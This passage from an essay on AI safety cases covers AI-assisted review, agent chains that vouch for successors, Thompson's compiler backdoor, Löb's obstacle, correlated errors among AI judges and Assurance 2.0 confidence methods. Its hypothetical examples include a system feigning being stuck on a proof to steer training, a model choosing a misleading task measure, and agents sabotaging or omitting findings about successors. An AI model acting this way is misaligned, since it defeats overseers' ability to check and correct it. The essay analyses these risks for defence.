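Most of these claims are much easier to check than the original argument. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a similar approach for informal proofs. An AI system divides a proof into blocks, and the checker checks each block for ill-defined terms, misused cited results and counterexamples. But the claim that nothing important is missing is almost as hard to judge as the whole argument. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that decomposition helps only if people can judge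 the parts better than the whole, and that experts will still disagree about some parts.

Reviewers can attack the claim about missing cases more effectively if they have something specific to look for. The economist's experience suggests that asking an AI system whether an argument is correct is a poor way to find a deep flaw. It may be better to tell one reviewer to assume that the definition misses a serious case and to find it, and another to find harmless behaviour that the definition wrongly includes. The first might find something like the omitted security flaw, and the second something like the poker bluff. Debate trains AI systems to conduct a similar contest.

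The team also needs a rule for what happens after an objection succeeds. In First Proof, referees could call an error minor only if they trusted a competent mathematician to fix it without further review. Scientific American reported that some solutions were still borderline. Nearly every successful objection to a definition would be major under this rule. For example, if the AI system adds a clause to its definition of deception to cover omissions, the clause changes which other behaviour counts as deception, so the reviewers have to go through their cases again.

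Developers can test the review team before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing it on finished research that is too recent to be in the model's training data, or on work that specialists can grade but the reviewers normally couldn't. They also suggest having one team prompt an AI system to hide errors in a set of papers while another team looks for them. If the reviewers receive 40 arguments, 20 of them flawed, and catch 18 of the flawed ones, their measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be below 70%. A team that rejects everything will catch every flaw, so developers should also count the sound arguments it rejects.

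A flaw inserted on purpose may be easier to spot than one that survived training on human approval, so the test should include real AI errors that earlier reviewers missed, such as those in the OpenAI preprints. To test reviewers on definitions, developers could use ones that a field accepted until somebody found a counterexample, and see whether reviewers who haven't heard of the counterexample can find it. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree on whether an objection is strong even when they disagree about the larger question, so this kind of test may work for narrow points. It can't show that a team is good at choosing between two definitions that have both survived every objection.

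Mathematicians get further evidence for a result when other people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki list independent use, formal checking and human reconstruction as grounds for confidence in a proof. Reviewers could gain confidence in a definition of deception in the same way if other laboratories adopted it and reported where it failed. That would probably take years, and a developer preparing a release is unlikely to wait.

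The developer can instead make the safety case depend less on which definition of deception is right. If the coding model neither states falsehoods nor leaves out serious flaws, it passes under both definitions, at least in these reviews. If the evidence covers only false statements, the safety case should say that the model does not state what it believes to be false, and avoid the word "deceive" so that readers can see omissions are not covered. Someone still has to judge whether that narrower claim is enough to let the model write the company's software.

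## Relying on the system under assessment

The developer could ask the coding model whether the narrower claim is enough. Even if the model says yes and gives sensible reasons, the developer should believe it only as far as they already believe the model is honest, and the safety case was meant to establish the model's honesty.

An argument of this kind is circular, because it relies on the system's honesty to show that the system is honest. But the coding model can still help with its own safety case by doing jobs in which it can't change the verdict, however mistaken or dishonest it is.

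### What each job lets the system do

| Job | Could a mistaken or dishonest system make an unsafe model look safe? |
|---|---|
| Propose a theory | Only if people accept a theory they should have rejected |
| Prove a theorem that people have stated | No, unless the proof exploits a fault in the checker |
| Formalise a claim | Yes, if nobody else compares the formal statement with the claim |
| Review somebody's work | Yes, by missing a flaw or keeping quiet about it |
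| Judge whether a theorem applies to the trained system | Yes, directly |

Writing proofs is the safest task to give the system under assessment. If people write the theorem statement and its definitions, and the proof is accepted by a sound proof-checking kernel that the system had no part in building, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why.

The system can still influence the developer's choices by not supplying a proof. Suppose a developer plans to use training method A or training method B, whichever gets a theorem first. The system could prove both theorems, but method B would train away one of the system's goals. It proves the theorem for A in a day and reports that it is stuck on B. The theorem it proved is true, but the developer ends up with the method that suits the system. The developer can prevent this by choosing the method before asking for proofs, or make it less likely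 by having another system try to prove the theorem for B.

A kernel offers no protection when the system under assessment decides whether a theorem is relevant. The coding model's safety case includes the claim that the company's tasks are close enough to the training tasks. Suppose the company has 1,000 tasks, and the model proposes comparing tasks by programming language and length. By that measure, 970 of them closely match something in training. But 40 of the company's tasks involve the login system, and none of the training tasks did. Comparing tasks by what the code protects would have flagged all 40. The verdict depended on the model's choice of measure, even though every number it reported was correct.

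A system that picks what people read has similar power. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select a few key papers, so that people have less evidence to combine. They point out that the developers would then have to trust the agent to judge which papers matter.

People can check an AI reviewer's objections but not its approval. A developer can therefore let the system under assessment review its own safety case, as long as only its objections count.

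### A chain of agents

The assessor will often be the previous model. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess the next. Copies of Agent N work with people on how to align Agent N+1, and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research at each step. At first they set the targets and assemble the evidence, but later they are more like a funding body that reads the results of a grant.

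The plan needs an Agent 0 that isn't scheming. No earlier agent can vouch for it, so people have to establish this some other way, and if they are wrong, Agent 0 could sabotage the research on its successors. Each step from one agent to the next also has to be small enough for Agent N to do the research that Agent N+1 requires. If Agent N+1 will also do alignment research, the developers have to estimate whether anyone will be able to check that research well enough to assess Agent N+2, because without that check the plan would fail even if Agent N+1 were honest.

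An innocent mistake can also pass from one agent to the next. Suppose Agent 3 invents an honesty score that counts false statements but ignores omissions, and the developers train Agent 4 to do well on it. Agent 4 then writes the report on Agent 5 and leaves out a test in which Agent 5 behaved oddly. Every sentence in the report is true, so Agent 4 keeps its high score, and the developers deploy Agent 5. By the time of Agent 8, the score looks well established after long use, although nobody has tested what it leaves out. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws in agent-proposed metrics to spread this way to all later research that relies on those metrics.

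If each link in a chain of ten has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the whole chain has about a 60% chance of being sound (0.95¹⁰). If all ten links instead depend only on one shared assumption that is 95% likely to be right, the chain has a 95% chance of being sound, but no link can reveal a mistake in the assumption.

Supporters of such plans answer that errors don't have to build up, because more capable agents might find and repair the mistakes of earlier ones. Nobody has shown that alignment errors get corrected this way. Agent 5 could repair Agent 3's score only if it had some other standard to judge the score by. Developers therefore have reason to keep some standards outside the chain, such as human-written definitions and a proof checker that no agent has modified.

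### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Programmers have known for decades that a flaw can pass from one generation of software to the next without appearing in anything people read. A compiler translates source code, which people read, into machine code, which the computer runs. A compiler is itself a program, and its developers usually compile each new version with the one before. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture of 1984, Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained how an attacker could exploit this:

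1. Change the compiler's source code so that the compiler recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles it.
2. Make a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both changes whenever it compiles that.
3. Compile this version, install it, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler puts both changes back whenever it compiles that code, so every later version has them too. Someone could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

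David A. Wheeler worked out a test for this attack in the 2000s, called diverse double-compiling. Let S be the compiler's clean source code, and let A be the suspect compiler, which its developers say they got by compiling S with A itself. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else:

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. Its machine code will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way. But if A is clean, X and A do the same job, since both are translations of S.
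2. Compile S with X to get another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit. Two compilers that do the same job turn the same source into the same machine code, so if A is clean, Y and A are identical.

If Y and A are identical, A can contain a hidden change only if T inserted the same one. T can be slow and old, and it can have its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect how T compiles S. The test requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. It shows only that A matches S, so somebody still has to read S.

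Thompson's attack is also possible in principle against Lean, since much of Lean is written in Lean and its developers build each version with an earlier one. Running the exported proof through several independent checkers guards against this, because a false proof would have to pass all of them. If the system under assessment wrote one of the checkers, the AI developer shouldn't count it.

Wheeler's test doesn't carry over to AI judgement because it depends on source code that determines exactly what the compiler should do, and nobody can write an equivalent text for a good judge of safety arguments. Two competent reviewers can disagree about a definition of deception without either having cheated. If they agree, the developer can learn less from their agreement the more likely they were to make the same mistake.

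### Why an agent can't simply prove its successor safe

If each agent in a chain proved that its successor was safe, the chain might not need to rely on judgement at all. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit this approach.

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. Write □P for "T proves P" and ⊥ for a contradiction. T is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, or in symbols ¬□⊥. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list:

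If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

In other words, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem covers every statement P, not just contradictions:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. It expresses trust in T's proofs of P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only if T also proves P.

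Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add ¬P to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves ¬□P, the statement that T does not prove P. But adding ¬P to T causes a contradiction exactly when T proves P, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, and therefore T proves P.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call the problem this creates for AI the Löbian obstacle. Consider an agent that takes an action a only after proving in T that the action is safe, which we can write as S(a). The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. To approve the successor in advance, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe:

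□S(a) → S(a), for every action a that the successor might consider

By Löb's theorem, T then proves S(a) for every one of those actions. If any of them is dangerous, T has proved something false. So if T proves only truths, the agent can approve its successor this way only when every action the successor might consider is safe, in which case the rule about finding a proof first adds no protection.

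An agent can get around this by building a successor that uses a weaker theory, one that T can prove reliable. That successor needs a still weaker theory for its own successor, and in the simplest version the chain ends after a fixed number of generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) describes the wider aim as reasoning reliably about future versions of an agent that may be far more intelligent than the current one. Such an agent can't list and check each of its successor's actions, so it needs some form of general trust.

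None of this affects a developer who runs each of Agent 5's proofs through the same outside kernel as it arrives. The kernel only has to compare each step with the rules of the logic, and it can do that without proving that the logic is consistent. People believe Lean's logic is consistent for other reasons, such as a proof that starts from a strong version of set theory. The obstacle would affect a developer who wanted a proof, in advance, that everything Agent 5 will ever certify is safe.

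Proposals for self-modifying systems use this difference. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that people can prove properties of a whole self-modifying system if every modification has to come with a proof. This presumably works only if the system can't rewrite the rule requiring proofs. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's line of research, preferred to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. They thought the obstacle was important for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but expected useful properties to be easier to prove with part of the system held fixed.

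### The case for deferring to AI advisors

Language models don't choose their actions by proving theorems in a fixed theory, and much of a safety case is beyond proof anyway. The alternative is to accept AI judgement and argue that it is good enough. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer can make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
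- The system could cause one, but the developer's controls would stop it.
- The system could cause one despite the controls, but it reliably behaves well.
- Credible AI advisors have judged the system to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. They call the last kind "deference" and compare it to the way regulators rely on human experts.

The advisors must be at least as good as human decision-makers at judging whether a system is safe, and they must give their best judgement. Clymer and colleagues think developers could easily verify the first condition by watching the advisors work. To check the second, developers could try to find out what an advisor believes by looking inside the model and compare this with what it tells them, though Clymer and colleagues think this may need substantial progress in interpretability. Developers could instead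 consult several advisors. The argument is that if they all agree the system is safe, they are unlikely to all be wrong unless they are faking good behaviour, which the developer would then have to rule out.

Deference is most useful for questions that people can't judge, such as whether thousands of pages of experiments show that a system is safe. But a developer can't build a track record for the advisors on questions where nobody knows the answers. Clymer and colleagues suggest working up to such questions, with trusted weaker systems helping to develop stronger ones. This approach again relies on a chain of agents, with the same problems.

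Supporters of deference also argue from the weaknesses of human oversight. If AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, the people who approve the results can't follow them, so their approval means little. People also make mistakes, leak secrets and seek their colleagues' approval. On this view, the developer only has to show that the AI system is more capable and more trustworthy than the people it would replace. To test its capability, the developer could work with it for several months, or run Carlsmith's string theory experiment, substituting two years of safety research for the string theory.

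This comparison is reasonable if the only alternative to AI judgement is approval by people who haven't properly checked the work. But a developer whose staff can't keep up could instead slow the research down. A safety case also has to show that the risk is acceptable, and showing that the staff would have done worse doesn't establish that.

In one version of the proposal, the developer asks an AI system with an excellent record whether to trust it. A "no" would be worth acting on, but a "yes" adds little evidence because a system that wanted the role for bad reasons would also say yes and would have tried to build the same record.

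Supporters recognise that if all the agents are copies of one model, a bad idea that persuades one will probably persuade them all, whereas a person might have noticed it spreading. They therefore require that the agents' failures be no more correlated with each other than with people's failures. Researchers can try to measure this, as they can the claim that advisors are unlikely to be wrong together.

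### Reviewers who miss the same flaws

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of the flaws in a set of arguments. If their misses are independent, both miss a given flaw 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses have correlation ρ and each reviewer misses a share p, the general formula is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of flaws. Adding the second reviewer reduces the number of missed flaws by 45%, compared with 90% if the two were independent.

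Adding more reviewers may then achieve almost nothing. For example, a correlation of 0.5 could arise because 5.3% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, while each reviewer independently misses 5% of the rest:

| Number of reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.3% |

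Recent measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better, then compared the verdicts with trusted labels. On a general set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

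Using models from different companies made little difference. On the general set, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Differences in capability mattered far more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was 0.07.

Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with an average correlation of ρ. The three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The estimate measures how much statistical information the votes contain and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

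*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of more than 350 models, found the same pattern. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they had different designs and developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

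These figures may overstate how often models share real mistakes, because the labels can be wrong too. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two judges each make independent mistakes 4% of the time. When a label is wrong, both judges will probably disagree with it, and the researchers will record a shared error. Each judge would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and the measured correlation would be about 0.46, even though the judges' mistakes are independent. The real labels may be much more accurate, but when judges are very accurate, the measured correlation is highly sensitive to label errors.

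*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge made correlated errors, and that the correlation persisted in the vendors' higher-tier models. Shared training could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters or conventions that nobody had told the judges about, and the data couldn't separate these explanations.

These studies undermine the assumption that several advisors are unlikely to be wrong together unless they are faking, although none of the studies is about reviewing proofs or arguments for safety. A developer whose safety case makes that assumption has to show that it holds for the advisors involved on this kind of question.

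### Choosing a second reviewer

A less capable reviewer can be the better choice, because it is less likely to miss the same flaws. If the two reviewers miss different shares of flaws, p and q, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose the first reviewer is a leading model that misses 10% of flaws. Adding a second leading model with the same miss rate, whose misses have a correlation of 0.56 with the first model's, would reduce the share of flaws missed to 6.0%. Adding instead a small model that misses 35% of flaws, with a correlation of 0.07, would reduce it to 4.5%.

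To get this benefit, the developer has to investigate whenever either reviewer objects, and a weak reviewer will probably raise more false alarms. Taking a majority vote instead can lose the benefit. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the group carried much more independent information than the three leading models from different companies, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three.

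Developers may also prefer an older, weaker model because they have long experience with it and doubt that it could carry out a complicated deception. But it may not be capable enough to find deep flaws in a new theory, in which case its independence doesn't help. It will also reject some sound work. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong if its own answer would have been incorrect. If the older model comes from the same company as the system under assessment, their errors are somewhat more likely to match.

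A reviewing model from another developer probably helps more against dishonesty than against ordinary mistakes. A hidden goal that arose in one company's training is less likely to be present in another company's model, and the second model has less reason to protect the first. This benefit is smaller if both companies trained on the same manipulated data, or if one trained its model on the other's outputs. Human reviewers differ from both models, but training on human approval favours flaws that people miss, so human and AI reviewers may overlook some of the same ones.

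A developer can measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap before relying on the pair. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For a safety case, the set could be 100 arguments with known flaws. If each reviewer misses 10 and their errors are independent, both will miss about one of the same arguments. If both miss the same six, the correlation between their errors is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56. This estimate is rough with so few cases, but reading those six arguments closely can help the developer decide which kinds of flaw to assign to a person or a different tool.

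## Combining checked results into a safety case

Even if the honesty theorem for the coding model has passed all its checks, the safety case still needs an argument connecting the results to a single claim, that the model will not plant backdoors.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and reviewing safety cases, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed mainly for conventional systems such as aircraft controls. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, keep a formal proof outside the safety case and bring in only its result, as evidence. For the honesty theorem, this would take three steps:

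1. The checkers' output supports a narrow claim: these kernels accepted a proof of this formal statement from these axioms.
2. The narrow claim supports a useful one: under this training method, every strategy that a model has no incentive to abandon is honest.
3. The useful claim supports a claim about the trained model: it is honest on tasks like those in training.

Each step can have a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. For step 2, the formal definitions must mean the same thing as the English sentence. For step 3, the model must meet the theorem's assumptions, including that training has converged.

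Bloomfield and Rushby also encourage developers to package such arguments as reusable "theories" that many safety cases can cite. An AI-written theorem about a common training method would be an obvious candidate. A mistake in its definition of "honest" would then weaken every safety case that cited the theorem.

### Adding up the doubts

The claim about the trained model loses the theorem's support if the proof checking, the formal statement or the assumptions fail. Call these failures A, B and C. For any two events,

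P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

since adding the two probabilities counts the overlap twice. Applying the same rule to "A or B" and C gives

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

Assurance researchers call this the sum of doubts. It holds whether or not the failures are independent. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them:

| Link | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
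| Proof checking | 0.0001 |
| Formal statement | 0.02 |
| Assumptions | 0.15 |
| At least one of them | at most 0.1701 |

The theorem therefore contributes a confidence of at least 0.8299 to the safety case. A perfect kernel would reduce the total doubt only from 0.1701 to 0.17, and a kernel a hundred times worse would raise it to 0.18. Halving the doubt about the assumptions would reduce the total to 0.0951. With numbers like these, a developer who has already run several current checkers should spend the next month reducing doubt about the assumptions.

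The safety case also needs the company's tasks to be close enough to the training tasks. If that claim has a 0.1 chance of being false, the total doubt is at most 0.2701. If a link fails, the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe that the model doesn't plant backdoors, but the failure isn't evidence that it does.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this calculation on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The sum is exact only when no two failures can happen together, although they wrote that it is exact when the failures are independent. For independent failures, the figure in the example would be 0.1671.

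The part of a safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied claims that a developer could take an AI system offline within a week of a new type of attack. It has seven components, and each needs about 99.3% confidence for the claim to reach 95%. With the lower figures they assumed for illustration, the doubts added up to more than 1, so the bound guaranteed no minimum confidence in the claim. They also point out that a more thorough safety case, with more claims written out, tends to get a lower score.

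One proposal is to get the input figures from a panel of language models that stand in for human experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But these models can share errors, as the measurements of AI judges showed, so an estimate could be reproducible and still wrong.

### Two lines of support for one claim

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), the two no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use, partly because it ignores why an argument has several parts. They now choose a formula according to how the supporting claims relate to each other. For two claims with confidences c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.8, the main options are:

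| Relation between the claims | Confidence in the conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion needs both | at least c₁ + c₂ − 1 | 0.70 |
| Both support the same conclusion, with independent weaknesses | 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) | 0.98 |
| Both support the same conclusion, and their weaknesses may coincide | at least the larger of the two | 0.90 |
| Each covers separate circumstances | weighted average | 0.85 with equal weights |

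Adding up the doubts still suits the honesty theorem, because its conclusion depends on every link. Averaging the doubts across circumstances is right if only one circumstance will arise, but it is easy to misuse. A coding model, for example, may work on all of a company's software, and a claim that it plants no backdoors has to hold for every part.

A theorem and behavioural tests that share a definition of "honest" can fail together, though a developer who has both may be tempted to use the second row. Suppose that if the definition is right, each would wrongly clear a dishonest model 5% of the time, independently of the other. Suppose also that the definition has a 2% chance of being wrong, in which case both would always clear the model. Each then clears a dishonest model 6.9% of the time overall. Multiplying these rates as if they were independent gives about 0.5%, but the correct probability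 that both clear the model is 0.98 × 0.05² + 0.02, or about 2.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the shared definition is wrong.

A Bayesian belief network does this kind of calculation for larger arguments. It is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. In this example, arrows would run from the definition to both the theorem and the tests. Someone has to draw these arrows by hand, because an ordinary safety case doesn't record which of its claims depend on a common source.

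Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a wrong specification makes a program more likely to be wrong and the tests less likely to detect the error. They report that an incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, or 13% if the developer first confirmed that the specification was testable. The inputs they print, which they admit are invented, give about 14% and 8%. The example therefore shows how a network can be used to locate a weakness, but not how large such weaknesses are in practice.

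### Ten papers with one assumption

The same problem affects whole bodies of research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might assume that the persona selection model, a theory of AI behaviour, is correct. Even if every paper were right given that assumption, the overall assessment could still be badly overconfident.

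An assumption shared by several papers can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose people start with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. An honest model would always produce ten reassuring papers, while a scheming one would pass each paper's tests 30% of the time. If all ten papers pass and are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 680,000. Now suppose the papers share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that a scheming model would pass every test if it is wrong. The probability then falls only to about 1 in 81, and an eleventh paper with the same assumption would hardly change it.

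Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to shared weights and training data among the agents, shared biases among the human reviewers, and shared methods and concepts in the research itself. Some correlations are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same interpretability technique. Others appear only in groups of three or more papers. Correlations can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

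One proposal is to have an agent periodically condense the research into a few new papers that people can read closely. A separate agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the condensed papers alone, and the developers could train for better predictions.

But the score measures how well the condensed papers reproduce the original conclusions, so they could repeat a false assumption and still score perfectly. They might not even mention the assumption if the second agent can predict the conclusions without it. Presumably the hope is that people are more likely to notice the assumption in three papers than in three hundred. Bowkis and colleagues list the idea as future research and report no test of it, and their ten papers are hypothetical. They suggest testing whether agents can combine forecasts of related events correctly, which would at least measure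 the skill the plan requires.

### Defeaters

A figure such as 0.15 doesn't show the reasons for doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires people to write down each reason why a step in the argument might fail, which is called a defeater. It proposes keeping every defeater in the safety case, together with what people did about it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A transcript in which the coding model hides a serious flaw would rebut the claim that the model is honest. A new soundness bug in the kernel would undercut the theorem, although the theorem might still be true.

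An open defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. People have to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt. They can accept it only if the chance of being wrong, combined with the worst consequences, is below a threshold they have set. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only after this work. A 15% doubt about whether the assumptions hold would probably be too large to accept, so the developer would have to get better evidence before combining any probabilities.

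Another approach is to count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score in which 9|10 means that people have resolved nine of ten defeaters. The score doesn't measure how much each defeater matters, and the unresolved one could be fatal. An AI system that wrote both the argument and the list of defeaters could also raise the score by adding trivial defeaters and resolving them.

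Outsiders are more likely to find the defeaters that matter. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. A reviewer attributed this partly to the lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), to which Barrett and Bloomfield contributed, applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people spent about four person-months on the review. Google DeepMind's argument started from the theoretical premise that a misaligned model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that the model lacked these abilities.

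The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had needed no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm. DeepMind's paper gave "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

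This shows how a premise can fail even when the tests built on it are sound. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also tried to weigh the evidence with probabilities, which helped their thinking but gave results they considered too subjective to report.

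DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one.

### The criticism from safety assurance

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think the problem starts earlier, because alignment researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas alignment researchers mostly write one when a model is finished, to argue that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing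 is only one part of the argument for their safety.

They also object to details, such as a published template that supports a claim directly with evidence and omits the argument that should connect the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. They propose identifying hazards first, then recording how each decision in training, deployment and later monitoring reduces the risk.

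A developer who plans to rely on an AI-written theorem would choose a training method partly because it lets them check the theorem's assumptions. If they look for a theorem after training, they may find only one whose assumptions the model nearly, but not fully, meets.

Recent proposals address part of the criticism. OpenAI's September guidelines call for a safety case before training starts, but they don't cover deployment. Buhl and colleagues have so far only sketched their debate-based safety case, in which training continues throughout deployment.

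Assurance practice has no ready solution. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large trained network. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with such networks. Assurance practice can show a developer where the argument is weak, but it can't supply the missing scientific understanding.

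### A record for one AI-written premise

An assessor can't repeat all this work for every theorem, but can ask to see what the developer did. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording how the system can change while the safety claim applies. It also separates what a company assures from what it relies on. In its example, RobotCorp assures its own configuration of a Gemini 2.5 agent but not the underlying model.

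A record for the honesty theorem could combine this with Lean's own procedures and the recommendations from the DeepMind review:

| Item | What the assessor would see | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The claim in English, the formal statement and every definition that affects its meaning | Lean's documentation for the formal part; inference for the rest |
| Readers | Who compared the two versions, what they checked and where they disagreed | Inference |
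| Checkers | Each checker's name and version, the date of the check and a stored copy of the exported proof | Inference from Lean's documentation and its 2026 bug reports |
| Axioms | The full list, with a reason for any beyond the standard three | Lean's documentation |
| Assumptions | Each assumption, the evidence that this model meets it, and anything the developer relies on without checking | The DeepMind review and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* |
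| AI involvement | Which model wrote, translated, checked or summarised each part, and how it is related to the system under assessment | Inference from Bowkis and colleagues' account of correlated errors |
| Known doubts | Every defeater, how people resolved it, and who accepted any that remain | Assurance 2.0 |
| Validity | The period and system versions covered, and the findings that would withdraw the premise | The DeepMind review; the specific findings are inference |

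The entry listing who read the work should also say what they didn't check, because names alone could mislead. The entries on AI involvement would let an assessor see that the same model wrote both the definition and the tests, and add the missing arrows to a belief network.

The DeepMind review asks for withdrawal conditions because developers keep improving many of the abilities that a safety case says a model lacks. A theorem has a similar problem, since the developer may change the training method or the model's tasks after people have checked its assumptions. For the honesty theorem, any of these findings should withdraw the premise until somebody has investigated:

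- A current checker rejects the stored proof.
- Someone finds a strategy that meets the formal definition of "honest" but leaves out serious flaws.
- Further training by an independent team moves the model to a noticeably different strategy, so it had probably not converged.
- The developer changes the training method, or gives the model a kind of work that the evidence doesn't cover.

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, every claim that depends on the premise then becomes unsupported, including the claim used to justify letting the model write the company's software. The record should state in advance whether the model stops work during the investigation, because otherwise the people waiting for the software will decide.
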